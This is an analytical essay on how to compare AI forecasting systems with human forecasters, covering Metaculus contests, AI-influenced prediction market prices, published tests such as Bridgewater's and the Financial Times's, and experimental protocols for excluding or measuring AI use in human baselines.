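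A season earlier, Wilson and Bash had suggested that the Pros might be getting better, possibly because of practice at working as a team and better AI tools for research. They also pointed to a Metaculus bot that used GPT-4o throughout. It placed 4th among the bots in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the fourth quarter, and 44th out of 45 in the first quarter of 2025. If it fell because the other bots improved, then the Pros must have improved too, since the bots' scores against them did not.

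This argument is reasonable, but each step is weak. GPT-4o's knowledge was becoming outdated, which could have made the bot worse in absolute terms. The bot's rank also depends on which other bots entered. Wilson and Bash themselves claim only weak evidence that the bots had improved on yes-or-no questions.

The intervals are also too wide to establish whether the bots gained or lost ground against the Pros. According to Metaculus, the true score could have been −15 in all four seasons. The bots' score fell by 8.7 points between the first season and the fourth, but the 95% interval for that change runs from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about 5. The bots could have made a modest gain on the Pros that was too small to detect with about 100 questions a season.

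The question types also changed. All of the 2024 questions were yes-or-no, and Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions in 2025. Bots were bad at multiple choice at first, scoring −37.5 on it in the first quarter of 2025. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bot team's scores for the first four seasons were −11.3, −8.9, −9.8 and −14.8. These scores changed less than the overall scores, so the new question types probably explain much of the apparent decline in early 2025, but they don't explain why better models failed to narrow the gap on yes-or-no questions.

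Slow adoption might explain that. Wilson and Bash report that most entrants in early 2025 did not use o1, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model in their comparison, because it cost too much. The winner, one of Metaculus's own bots, combined o1 with a news search and a short prompt. So the bot team included systems that lagged behind the best model available. Metaculus also picked a new team every season and simplified its selection method in early 2025, so the table doesn't follow the same ten bots over time.

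By spring 2026 the gap had almost gone, although the Pros had better AI tools than ever. This doesn't refute the idea that AI was helping the Pros keep up, because the bots had also improved in ways that had little to do with the underlying model. Metaculus's best simple bot fell from 2nd place in mid-2025 to 18th in spring 2026, as other developers learned to build better research systems around the same models. If the Pros had come to rely on AI more heavily, that alone would also have narrowed the gap. The idea that AI was helping the Pros is consistent with both a steady gap and a shrinking one, so these scores can't test it.

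The small samples, new question types and slow adoption of better models are enough to explain the results of the first four seasons without any improvement by the Pros. Still, AI quite likely helped the Pros somewhat, though we can't tell how much from the scores. Even if we knew that the Pros had improved, the cause could be practice as a team. A more direct test would compare the unchanged GPT-4o bot with the Pros, instead of with other bots, on each season's yes-or-no questions. If the Pros were improving, that bot should have fallen further behind them, although we would have to account for its ageing knowledge.

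### The Metaculus Cup

Astral Codex Ten cites the Metaculus Cup as evidence that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters. The Cup is a seasonal contest on Metaculus's main site that anyone can enter, and it differs from the contest between bots and Pros in most relevant ways.

An AI won the contest for the first time in summer 2026. The Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, in a field of hundreds. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot finished ahead of bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

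The chance of bots taking three of the top five places by luck depends on what share of the serious entrants were bots. If a tenth were, and the bots were no better than the people, at least three bots would reach the top five less than 1% of the time. If a quarter were, it would happen about 10% of the time. Luck is therefore a possible explanation but not a very good one, especially since de Neufville counted five bots in the top ten shortly before the contest ended. He still calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

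Individual places in the Cup are noisy. In early 2025, when the contest was called the Quarterly Cup, it had 42 questions and 617 participants. Wilson and Bash's simple bot, which ran o1, came 25th. One question asked what place the better of Metaculus's two bots in the contest would take, and the o1 bot forecast this much better than the crowd did. That question alone moved it from 34th place to 25th.

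In its announcement for bot makers, Metaculus (2026) said bots may enter the Cup but can't win its prizes. The announcement has no rule about human entrants using AI. The prize restriction applies to bot accounts and doesn't stop a person from submitting a chatbot's forecast as their own. Since only people can win the $5,000, someone with a good bot has a small incentive to enter its forecasts by hand. There's no evidence that anyone has done this, but the final ranking wouldn't show it.

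Some serious forecasters work with AI. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the newspaper that he treats the company's AI like another professional forecaster. An entrant who works this way counts as human on the leaderboard, so the Cup is best understood as a contest between automated systems and people with an unknown amount of AI help.

The newspaper points out that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and that Cup questions don't test forecasts over several years.

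### When the crowd's forecast becomes visible

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens and reveals it later. When Wilson and Bash compared the bot team with the Cup crowd, they scored both at the moment of the reveal so that the bots couldn't copy the crowd. They don't report how long the delay was.

In the Cup itself, by contrast, entrants can keep updating their forecasts, and Metaculus scores them over the life of the question, including after the crowd's forecast is revealed. From then on, a person or a bot that takes part like an ordinary user can copy that forecast. It would be a good one to copy, since Metaculus says the Community Prediction has placed in the top ten on the site's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. A person's or bot's high rank in the Cup can therefore reflect good use of the crowd's forecast as well as independent judgement.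 Nobody has published how much the winning bots relied on it.

The bots might also influence the Community Prediction, if Metaculus counts their forecasts in it. Metaculus describes it as a recency-weighted median "of all forecasters", but doesn't say whether that includes bots. Taken literally, the phrase would include them, but it may be shorthand. Wilson and Bash likewise describe combining the forecasts of all Cup participants, in a season when they had entered two bots of their own. Two bots among 617 participants would have made almost no difference.

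More bots could have a larger effect, though using a median limits their influence. If 90 people and ten bots forecast a question with equal weight, and all ten bots are above the human median, the combined median would be at about the 56th percentile of the people's forecasts. That shift is small if the people broadly agree and larger if they are divided. Recency weighting would increase the bots' influence, since a bot can renew its forecast automatically (the o1 bot did so every two days), while many people forecast a question only once.

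Even if Metaculus excludes bots completely, AI can still influence the Community Prediction through people who use AI when forecasting. Excluding bots would ensure only that a person submitted each forecast.

### One AI score and several human baselines

In the first quarter of 2025, the Pros beat the bot team by 17.7 points, while the Cup crowd beat a bot team by 4.8. The second comparison had 27 questions, too few for Wilson and Bash to calculate a reliable margin of error, and the two sets of questions were different. But it was already clear that the gap between bots and people would depend on which group of people was used.

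Lu found that the choice of human baseline could change whether a model appeared to beat the crowd. The best model, o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 on the Metaculus questions. Lu compared this with two human crowd scores. o3 looked better than a crowd that scored 0.149, but worse than one that scored 0.121, a figure from the ForecastBench researchers. Both crowd scores came from earlier studies, so neither crowd had answered Lu's questions.

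Lu acknowledges that Brier scores from different question sets aren't directly comparable, and says only that the models "ostensibly" surpass the crowd. Even if the questions had been equally hard, o3's lead over the weaker crowd was only about 1.4 times the standard error of o3's score. So the study doesn't establish that models had overtaken the Metaculus crowd.

The comparison with experts is stronger because Metaculus paid forecasters with good records to answer some of the same questions. They forecast 157 of the 334 questions in Lu's main set and 41 of another 130. The models did significantly worse than these experts.

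The experts made their forecasts in 2024, months before OpenAI released o3, the model that came closest to matching them. They may have consulted GPT-4o or another model of the time, but because they couldn't have used o3, Lu's comparison is closer to a test against unaided people than the 2026 contests are. It can't simply be repeated with current models, because the outcomes have been public since 2024 and a newer model may have learned them in training.

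## What does it show when AI matches a market in which AIs trade?

An AI that matches such a market forecasts about as well as people and AIs trading together. To know how it compares with people alone, we'd need to know how far AI traders had moved the price. There seems to be no published figure for the share of trading on Kalshi, Polymarket or Manifold that comes from AI forecasters.

### How a bot moves a price

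Traders in a prediction market post offers to buy or sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. A trading bot buys when its own probability for the event is higher than the price, because it then expects the contract to pay more than it costs. When its probability is lower, it sells, or buys the opposite contract.

Suppose the price is 60 cents, the bot's forecast is 75%, and other traders are offering 100 contracts at each price from 61 to 70 cents. The bot buys all 1,000 contracts, cheapest first, for $655. The last trade was at 70 cents, so the market's probability is now 70%. If the bot's forecast is right, the contracts are worth $750 on average, an expected profit of $95. The bot might stop buying before the price reaches 75 cents because of fees, a limited budget or the risk that its forecast is wrong.

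If a researcher now tests the same AI against the market, the gap is 5 points (75% against 70%), down from 15 before the bot traded. The new price is two thirds of the way from the old price to the bot's forecast, so the AI weight is two thirds.

If 75% was the best possible forecast, the AI's lead in expected Brier score shrinks even more than the gap. Each price's expected score is worse than the AI's by the square of the price's distance from 75%, which is 0.0225 for the old price of 60% and 0.0025 for the new price of 70%. The lead therefore shrinks by eight ninths. If the old price was right instead, the AI's deficit shrinks much less, from 0.0225 to 0.0125.

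The price may not stay at 70%. Traders who still think the event has a 60% chance can sell at 70 cents and push the price back down. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses a simple benchmark in which the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each commits. There, the bot would have to supply two thirds of the money to hold the price at 70% against people who stay at 60%. It would need less if other traders took the rising price as a sign that someone knew something they didn't.

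Real prices don't have to equal an average of beliefs, as Crane and Strumpf acknowledge. A bot's share of trading can also differ greatly from its influence on the price. One that buys at 59 cents and sells at 61 all day may account for much of the volume without moving the price.

A single bot is also much more likely to influence a small market than a busy one. With 10,000 contracts on offer at each price instead of 100, the same move from 60% to 70% would cost $65,500, most of the portfolio that FutureSearch started with on Kalshi.

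### How much AI trading is there?

Researchers have measured how concentrated trading is, but not how much of it AI does. Crane and Strumpf analysed anonymised records of Kalshi's election markets from 4 October to 5 November 2024. Roughly 400 accounts, or 0.2% of users, made more than 5,000 trades each, and together they accounted for 78.7% of the dollar volume. Crane and Strumpf write that anyone trading this often is "monitoring the market continuously or trading by algorithm", but they don't estimate how many traders did each.

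Even a count of algorithms would include many trading programs that follow fixed rules and never consult a language model, so it would not show how many AI forecasters were trading. The records also date from a time when bots were clearly behind the Pros on Metaculus, so AI forecasts probably had little influence on these prices, though their influence on market prices may no longer be small.

Trading on Polymarket is similarly concentrated. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the largest 1% of wallets (Polymarket accounts) made up 79.2% of the amount traded. But one person may use several wallets, and several people may share one, as *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out. Trades are public, but under pseudonyms. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) used wallet addresses to measure concentration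 and look for wallets trading with themselves, without trying to identify anyone. There seems to be no comparable concentration figure for Manifold.

Two developers of AI forecasters say that AI is probably affecting markets already or soon will. Veniamin Veselovsky, a cofounder of Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that ordinary investors may soon be unable to profit on Kalshi and Polymarket because the sites "will soon just be dominated by AI forecasting systems", which implies that AI doesn't dominate them yet. Toby Shevlane of Mantic said that AI forecasting was probably already having a small impact on financial markets, since some of his customers use it when making trading decisions. Both men know their own systems first-hand, but both sell AI forecasts, and neither said what share of trading AI accounts for.

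We can't work out the volume from reported profits either. Veselovsky's cofounder, Theo Summer, made about $1.9 million on Kalshi. The heaviest traders in Crane and Strumpf's data earned 1.5% on each dollar they traded. To make his profit at that rate, Summer would have had to trade about $129 million, but less than $10 million at a return of 20%.

If AI trading is already substantial, it could have made prices more or less accurate. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reviews studies of financial markets, most of which found that algorithmic trading helps prices reflect information, though one found that it can discourage traders from gathering information. The paper also covers a study of prediction markets, which found that a small minority of traders were well informed and that markets with such traders forecast better than markets without them. AI forecasters may now belong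 to that minority. If so, they have made the market harder to beat.

However, bots built on similar models may make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated a market with ten language-model traders, each of which bet only when its confidence in an answer exceeded the price. The traders were all correct or all incorrect on a question more often than independent forecasters would have been. If such bots set a real price, an AI built on a similar model would agree with the market even when both were wrong.

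### Bridgewater's forecaster and the market

The hedge fund Bridgewater tested its own forecasting system against market prices and superforecasters. The system sends ten agents to research a question separately, and a supervising agent then looks up the facts they disagree about. A final step moves the combined probability away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. The technical report, *AIA Forecaster*, gives these results:

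| Brier score (lower is better) | Questions | AI system | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.100 | Market: 0.111 | Not significant |
| Past markets, resolved April–May 2025 | 1,610 | 0.126 | Market: 0.111 | 0.057 |
| The same past markets, AI and market combined | 1,610 | 0.106 | Market: 0.111 | Not given |
| ForecastBench questions from 2024 | 498 | 0.108 | Superforecasters: 0.111 | 0.15 |

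For the live test, the researchers drew 250 open markets on politics, economics and technology each night from 15 to 21 August 2025. Only 64 had closed by 26 August, which the researchers say is too few to distinguish the system from the market. On the past markets, a larger gap over 1,610 questions fell just short of significance, so a gap of 0.011 over 64 questions could easily be chance. All 64 also closed within 11 days, so the result has little bearing on longer-term forecasts.

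The live test has the advantage that nobody knew the outcomes yet. The researchers also withheld the market prices and blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. The system might still have read a news article that quoted the odds, but it couldn't copy the price directly from those sites. However, other AIs could have been trading in the markets that supplied the baseline.

The researchers also scored the system on 1,750 forecasts for markets that were still open, using the market price in place of the outcome. The mean squared difference between the system's forecasts and the price was 0.052 when it could search the news and 0.091 when it couldn't, which the researchers took as a sign that searching helped. That is reasonable if prices are accurate, but if AIs trade in those markets, closeness to the price is partly agreement with other AIs. Still, the system was not reproducing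 the price, since 0.052 corresponds to a typical gap of about 23 percentage points.

The past markets are more informative about AI trading. The researchers asked about each of 322 markets at five dates, which gave 1,610 questions. The system did worse than the market, but the best combination of the two gave the system about a third of the weight (95% interval 12% to 47%) and scored better than the market alone. According to the mixing formula, an improvement of this size implies that the system and the market typically differed by about 21 points.

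If bots with similar forecasts had already moved these prices as far as their forecasts justified, adding the system's forecast would not have improved accuracy. So prices in spring 2025 did not yet reflect everything a system like this could contribute. If more such bots start trading, combining the system's forecasts with market prices should help less, even if the bots get better. The researchers similarly note that widely available AI forecasts may make later forecasting harder in adversarial settings like financial markets.

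The report calls the system indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.15) but says it underperforms the market on the past markets (p = 0.057). Neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level, so by the standard used for the superforecasters, the system would also be indistinguishable from the market. The evidence suggests that the system does worse than the market and perhaps slightly better than the superforecasters, but it doesn't establish either.

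The superforecaster comparison is also retrospective, so the system's searches could have returned articles written after the event. The researchers estimate that 1.65% of search results revealed later information. When they replaced the forecasts on the worst-affected questions with 50%, the score worsened by 0.0007, compared with a lead of 0.0034. However, their automatic check for leaks missed 9 of the 25 they found by hand. Leaks are probably not the main reason for the result, but they may have contributed.

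### The *Financial Times* test

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, whose superforecasters the newspaper used, the AI matched the market. The newspaper wrote that the AI "at least does not perform worse". The test used past decisions, with controls meant to keep the AI from knowing the outcomes.

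The AI's explanations of its forecasts suggest why it matched the market. For the April 2026 meeting, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it named Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which converts the prices of interest rate futures into probabilities, as its starting points. A system that starts with the market's probability and changes it only slightly will score about the same as the market. The newspaper concluded that the AI can't yet identify the market's errors and improve on its forecasts.

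The AI and the market could influence each other. An AI might read a Polymarket price that other AIs had helped to set, adopt it, and then appear to match the market. We know the market influenced the AI, because its explanations mention market prices, but we have no measurement of how much AI influenced the market. AI's influence on interest rate futures is probably small compared with that of the banks and funds that trade them in enormous volumes, but it could be larger on Polymarket.

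The sample is also small. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered only about 14 decisions, and many of them are nearly certain a week in advance. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. When the cut happens, a forecast of 92% scores 0.0064 and a forecast of 100% scores a perfect 0. But if the cut hadn't happened, the 100% forecast would have scored 1, which equals the combined score of about 156 correct forecasts at 92%. A few meetings without a surprise can't show whether that much confidence is wise.

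Superforecasters have a longer record on these questions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier *Financial Times* analysis in which they were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024–2025. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that Polymarket's claim to be the most accurate source does not hold up against the company's superforecasters on 25 central bank decisions. Good Judgment has an interest in showing that its superforecasters beat markets, although the *Financial Times* did its own analysis. If they do beat markets, matching the market on interest rates is easier than matching the best human forecasters.

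### What trading profits show

Summer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history according to the Hindustan Times. One advantage of a profit like this over most tests of AI forecasting is that it depends on the prices at which the bot traded. In the example above, the bot makes its expected $95 from the 15-point gap, while a researcher who tests it afterwards finds a gap of only 5 points. Trading also happens before the outcome is known, so leaked answers are much less of a worry than in a retrospective test.

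But a trader can make money without being better at forecasting. Suppose a court ruling raises the chance of an event from 40% to 90%. A bot that reads the ruling within seconds can buy at close to 40 cents. An hour later everyone agrees on 90%, so a test then would find no difference between the bot and the market. The bot's advantage came from speed, and a human with an hour to read the ruling would have given the same forecast.

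A trader can also make up for a small advantage by placing many bets. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to decide how much to bet, whereas an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week. Some traders don't need a forecast, because they earn the difference between the prices at which they buy and sell. According to Crane and Strumpf, people who held positions on both sides of a contract accounted for four fifths of the volume among Kalshi's more active election traders in 2024.

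Reports about trading also concentrate on the winners. Summer multiplied his money by about 55,000. If prices are fair and there are no fees, nobody's chance of doing this can exceed 1 in 55,000, whatever their strategy, because the average trader must break even. But if a million people staked everything trying for such a return, about 18 could succeed by luck. Few people gamble like that, and someone who spreads their money over hundreds of markets is far less likely to make such a return by chance. So Summer's result probably involved a good deal of skill, but the size of the return would be stronger evidence if someone had singled out his account before he made the money.

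*Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) makes the same point about Polymarket. Picking the wallets with the highest past profits doesn't show that their owners had special expertise beforehand. Following accounts chosen in advance would avoid this problem. FutureSearch's 6% gain on Kalshi between June and early September is less striking than Summer's, but it is easier to interpret because of the initial $100,000. It still covers only about three months of trading, and part of it could be luck.

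A company can also profit from trading without ranking among the most accurate forecasters. Preseen missed the top five in the summer Metaculus Cup despite Summer's success on Kalshi. The Cup rewards accurate forecasts on a fixed set of questions, but a trader can ignore any question where the price looks right.

A forecaster that fails to make money isn't necessarily bad, either. If a bot forecasts 62%, the price is 60 cents and trading costs 3 cents per contract, the bot can't expect to profit, even if its forecast is better than the market's. Arora and Malpani (2026) tested simple trading agents on recorded Kalshi markets in *PredictionMarketBench* and found that agents that trade too freely can lose money both on fees and when their contracts settle.

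Alexander asked the developer who had made the fortune on Kalshi whether he could do it again. The developer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. If that is right, AI traders have already corrected some of the errors in Kalshi's prices. A new AI would then beat today's prices by less than it would have beaten prices a year earlier.

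### When is a market still a human baseline?

Prices from before late 2022 are a good human baseline, apart from whatever simple trading algorithms contributed. Prices from 2024 are probably still close to one, especially in busy markets, because there was little reason to let the weak AI forecasters of the time trade on their own judgement. By 2026 it is no longer safe to assume that prices on Kalshi or Polymarket are close to a human baseline. A current price could still be one if the platform's records showed that AI traders had hardly moved it. A low AI share of trading volume wouldn't be enough to show this, since a few well-timed trades can move a small market.

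An AI-influenced price can still serve as a benchmark for the best available forecast. A company deciding whether to pay for an AI forecaster can look up the market price for free, so it wants to know whether the AI beats that price, whoever set it. An AI that reliably beats it adds something that the people and other AIs in the market had not.

Small markets may not work even as this kind of benchmark. In the 2024 presidential race, the Kalshi prices that Crane and Strumpf studied had a better Brier score than every poll-based model. But in 24 House races that attracted less than $250,000 of trading in total, Kalshi scored 0.241 and the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 (lower is better). An AI that beat Kalshi on those races might have been no better than a public polling model. A bot could also move prices most cheaply in small markets like these.

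A tie with an AI-influenced market is the hardest result to interpret, because the AI may be as good as the people trading there, it may have copied the price, or AIs similar to it may have moved the price towards its forecasts.

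## How can an evaluation keep AI out of the baseline, or measure its share?

The most reliable way is to randomly assign forecasters to work with or without AI, supervise those who work without it, and run the AI on the same questions at the same time. No published study seems to have done all of this. Researchers who already have a set of crowd forecasts can still test whether the AI adds anything to them. They can also estimate how the crowd would have scored without AI, but only by assuming how much weight the crowd gave to AI.

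### Should the human forecasters have access to AI?

Forecasters without AI show how well people can forecast by themselves. They are also the better baseline for measuring AI's progress, because their accuracy doesn't rise whenever a company releases a better model. The main objection to using them is that professional forecasters may normally use AI for research. In that case, an organisation thinking of replacing them with a bot learns little from seeing the bot beat people who had to give up their usual tools.

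Forecasters who can use AI are the right baseline for that organisation, but the result of the comparison soon goes out of date because it depends on which AI tools the forecasters had and how well they used them. Researchers have to repeat the comparison as the tools improve.

The choice affects how to test a well-known prediction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are especially confident that it won't meaningfully outperform teams of people with simple automated tools. They argue that these events are partly random, so much of the forecasting error is unavoidable, and that trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

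The Brier score shows how little an AI could gain over a team that is "close to the limit". A forecast's expected score worsens with the square of its distance from the best possible probability. If a team is typically five percentage points away, the most any AI can beat it by is 0.0025, and at ten points the most is 0.01. For comparison, superforecasters led the best model on ForecastBench by 0.026 in 2024.

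Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would be meaningful, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. They also leave open what counts as a simple automated tool. A program that averages the team's forecasts presumably does. If the tools include the AI being tested, the team can always tie by submitting its forecast, so the AI can win only if people make its forecasts worse. (That can happen, as Csaszar and colleagues found when they added people's judgement to the best model's in the Kickstarter study.)

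Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls the prediction a great test case and expects a decisive answer within two years, based on whether AI levels off near the best humans or keeps improving. But if people adopt better AI as it appears, AI's lead over them could level off even while AI keeps improving. Testing the prediction therefore requires teams without AI as well as teams with specified tools.

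Good Judgment prefers superforecasters who work with AI because its goal is the best probability estimate. That goal is sensible for a forecasting company, but pursuing it doesn't show how much more accurate the combination is than superforecasters or AI alone. An experiment that includes people with and without AI could measure the difference.

### A randomised protocol

*AI-Augmented Predictions*, the chatbot experiment with 991 people, comes closest to the design needed. Schoenegger and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups and registered their analysis plan in advance, but they gave every group a chatbot because they worried that people without one would rush through the questions. Giving everyone the same minimum time and asking for a short written explanation would address that worry without a chatbot.

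They also excluded people who ignored their chatbot. This can undo some of the benefit of random assignment, since the people who ignore a good chatbot may differ from those who ignore a bad one. It is safer to score everyone as a member of their assigned group.

A stronger experiment would work as follows:

1. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers register how they will choose questions, score forecasts and compare groups. They also fix the equivalence margin and the version of the AI.
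2. They recruit people who are willing to join any group, then assign them at random to work without AI, to use AI freely, or to see the tested AI's forecast. They balance the groups by past accuracy.
3. Everyone makes an independent forecast, before seeing any AI output, market price or other person's forecast.
4. One group then uses AI as it likes and another sees only the AI's probability. The group without AI gets the same extra time. Everyone submits a final forecast.
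5. The AI forecasts the same questions when the final human forecasts are due, with access to the same news but not to the human forecasts or market prices.
6. The researchers hide each group's forecasts from the other groups and from the AI until the question closes. They log which tools people use and save their conversations with AI.

The extra time for the group without AI matters because people may improve their forecasts just by thinking again. When the forecasts are made also matters. In the Metaculus contests, the Pros had three days to forecast and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, so the bots may have seen news that appeared after a Pro's last update.

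Good Judgment has proposed an ongoing contest with questions from real decision-makers and an open dashboard of forecasts. People and bots could copy each other's forecasts from the dashboard. Publishing each forecast only after its question closes would prevent this.

The independent forecasts let researchers measure the AI weight directly. The weight is how far someone moves toward the AI's forecast after seeing it, divided by the distance between that forecast and their first one. The calculation becomes unstable when the two forecasts are almost equal, because the divisor is close to zero. It is better to estimate one weight from all the revisions together, after subtracting how much people revise without AI.

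Asking for a first forecast may change how people use AI. In Ming's small study, people who used a model to check their own earlier guess did much worse than those who reasoned with it. To test for this effect, the researchers could let a random half of the people with free access to AI skip the first forecast and see whether the two halves differ.

#### How many people and questions?

Schoenegger and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,148 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation). Nobody can recruit that many superforecasters. ForecastBench had 39 in 2024, which would leave 13 in each of three groups.

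Every superforecaster can work under each condition on different questions, with the condition assigned at random for each question. Differences in skill between people then matter much less. However, someone who learns a useful approach from AI may later apply it to questions they forecast without AI. If the forecasters work in teams, as Good Judgment recommends, everyone in a team has to work under the same condition on a given question, or the AI's ideas will spread in discussion.

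More questions also help. The margin of error that Metaculus reported for its spring 2026 contest implies that the difference between the bots' and Pros' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. With that spread, the contest would have needed about 310 questions, rather than the 99 it had, for an 80% chance of showing that two equal teams are within three points of each other.

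#### Which comparison answers which question?

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AI alone and people without AI | Whether AI forecasts better than unaided people |
| AI alone and people who may use AI | Whether AI forecasts better than people as they now work |
| People who may use AI and people without it | How much access to AI helps people |
| People who see the AI's forecast and people without AI | How much the AI's number alone changes accuracy |
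| People without AI, and their forecast averaged with the AI's | Whether the AI adds to what unaided people know |

Suppose the AI scores 0.090, people without AI 0.095 and people who may use AI 0.085, where lower is better. The AI has then overtaken unaided people, but an organisation whose forecasters may use AI would get worse forecasts if it replaced them with the AI. When researchers compare crowd forecasts, each crowd should have the same number of people, since averaging more forecasts usually improves accuracy.

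### Can researchers enforce a ban on AI?

A supervised session is the strictest option. Forecasters work in a room without their phones, on computers that open only approved news sites and a search tool without AI summaries. They may still read news written with AI or remember an AI forecast they saw before the session. Supervision also works only for short sessions, so it can't reproduce a tournament in which people follow a question for months.

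Some people may refuse to take part if they can't use AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in a study of experienced programmers. The programmers submitted tasks, which METR randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. More programmers than before declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR therefore thinks its estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers is probably too low.

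When researchers choose the questions, forecasters can't hold any back, but they can still decline to take part or quit partway through. If the heaviest AI users do so, those who remain won't be typical of today's forecasters. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps higher pay. People who have relied on AI for years may also forecast worse without it than they did before they had it, and neither change would fix that.

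#### Online studies

Most studies with hundreds of participants have to run online, where enforcement is weaker. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), a writing experiment, the researchers asked participants to work in full-screen mode, tested whether they had read the AI policy, and blocked pasting for those who had to write without AI. These and other checks led the researchers to remove 35 people from their second study. These measures would not stop a forecaster from copying a number from a chatbot on a phone.

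Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), 720 people on Prolific summarised medical abstracts. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used a language model. The estimate fell to 15.9% when people were directly asked not to use one and were shown the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text. A vaguer request to write "in your own words" had no significant effect.

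Declarations miss many AI users. Of 31 people whose behaviour strongly suggested that they had used a model, only 11 admitted it. Two years later, Xu and Malkin told participants that the answer wouldn't affect their pay, and all 150 on Prolific denied using AI, although the researchers suspected that 8% of one group of 50 had used it. People have little reason to claim AI use falsely, so declarations are still worth collecting as a minimum, but they don't give a reliable rate.

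Browser logs can record typing speed, pasting and switches to other windows. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends logging attempts to paste even when pasting is disabled, but warns that recording which pages people visit may break legal or institutional rules. Without that record, researchers can't tell whether a forecaster who left the window opened a chatbot or a news site. Xu and Malkin found that frequent window switching was a poor sign of AI use even in an opinion survey, where people didn't need to look anything up. In a forecasting study, honest participants should switch windows often to look up information.

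Veselovsky and colleagues point out that blocking pasting also stops researchers from using it to identify AI users. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting in a survey on Mechanical Turk, 13.7% of the responses had no typing data, which suggests that some people had tampered with the survey's code.

Software and human readers can sometimes recognise AI-written answers, but both make mistakes, especially with short texts. Asking forecasters to explain their reasoning gives researchers more to examine than a probability alone. However, a forecaster may take a number from a chatbot and explain it in their own words, or make their own forecast and have a chatbot tidy the explanation.

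#### How often do people use AI anyway?

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use more directly. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who also worked on Prolific, and matched them to 712,930 study submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of these people had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but they used it for only 1% of their submissions. That share didn't detectably rise over the period.

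Just over half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. The researchers also found 60 assisted submissions where the conversation showed that the study had banned AI, and for which Prolific had a record of the payment decision. All 60 were paid. The researchers usually didn't know a study's rules, so we can't calculate a compliance rate from this, but it suggests that people have little to lose by breaking the rules.

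At the 1% rate, AI use would have little effect on the forecasts of public panels on Prolific. If 1% of a panel's members take two thirds of their forecast from an AI, the AI's weight in the average forecast is about 0.007. If the AI is as accurate as the crowd and typically differs from it by 14 percentage points, this would improve the crowd's Brier score by about 0.0001. If about 30% of members used AI, as Veselovsky and colleagues estimated for summarising, the improvement would be about 0.003.

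The rate of AI use in a forecasting study could be well above 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid studies, and forecasting studies are often both. They also observed only ChatGPT, although about three quarters of the participants used another AI service more than once a month. But they studied weekly ChatGPT users, who probably use AI more than the average Prolific participant. None of this evidence covers superforecasters or Pros, who have more at stake in their accuracy and more experience with forecasting tools.

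### Keeping bots out of crowd forecasts and prices

A forecasting platform can leave bots out of its crowd forecast if it knows which accounts they control. In its 2024 bot contest, Metaculus accepted forecasts only from bot accounts and banned people from submitting each forecast by hand, which keeps human judgement out of the bots' forecasts. Even when a platform leaves bot accounts out of the crowd forecast, AI can still influence it, because a person can submit a chatbot's forecast from an ordinary account.

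Publishing separate human and bot forecasts for the same questions is more useful than discarding the bots. Metaculus takes most of the questions in its 2026 bot contests from its regular feed to compare the bots with the Community Prediction. With a human-only version of that prediction, researchers could see how far the two groups disagree and whether each has information the other lacks. But if people can see the bots' forecast, the two will influence each other, so the platform should also save the human forecast from before either becomes visible. That saved forecast will miss later news, so researchers should compare it with bot forecasts from the same time.

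An evaluator can recalculate a median without the bots, but not a market price, because the bots' trades change what other people do. Suppose a bot pushes a price from 60 to 70 cents. A person who would have bought at 62 cents now has no reason to buy, and someone else decides to sell at 69. Deleting the bot's trades from the record doesn't restore the missed purchase or undo the sale. A platform could run a separate market for verified people, but it would probably attract fewer traders, and they could still consult AI.

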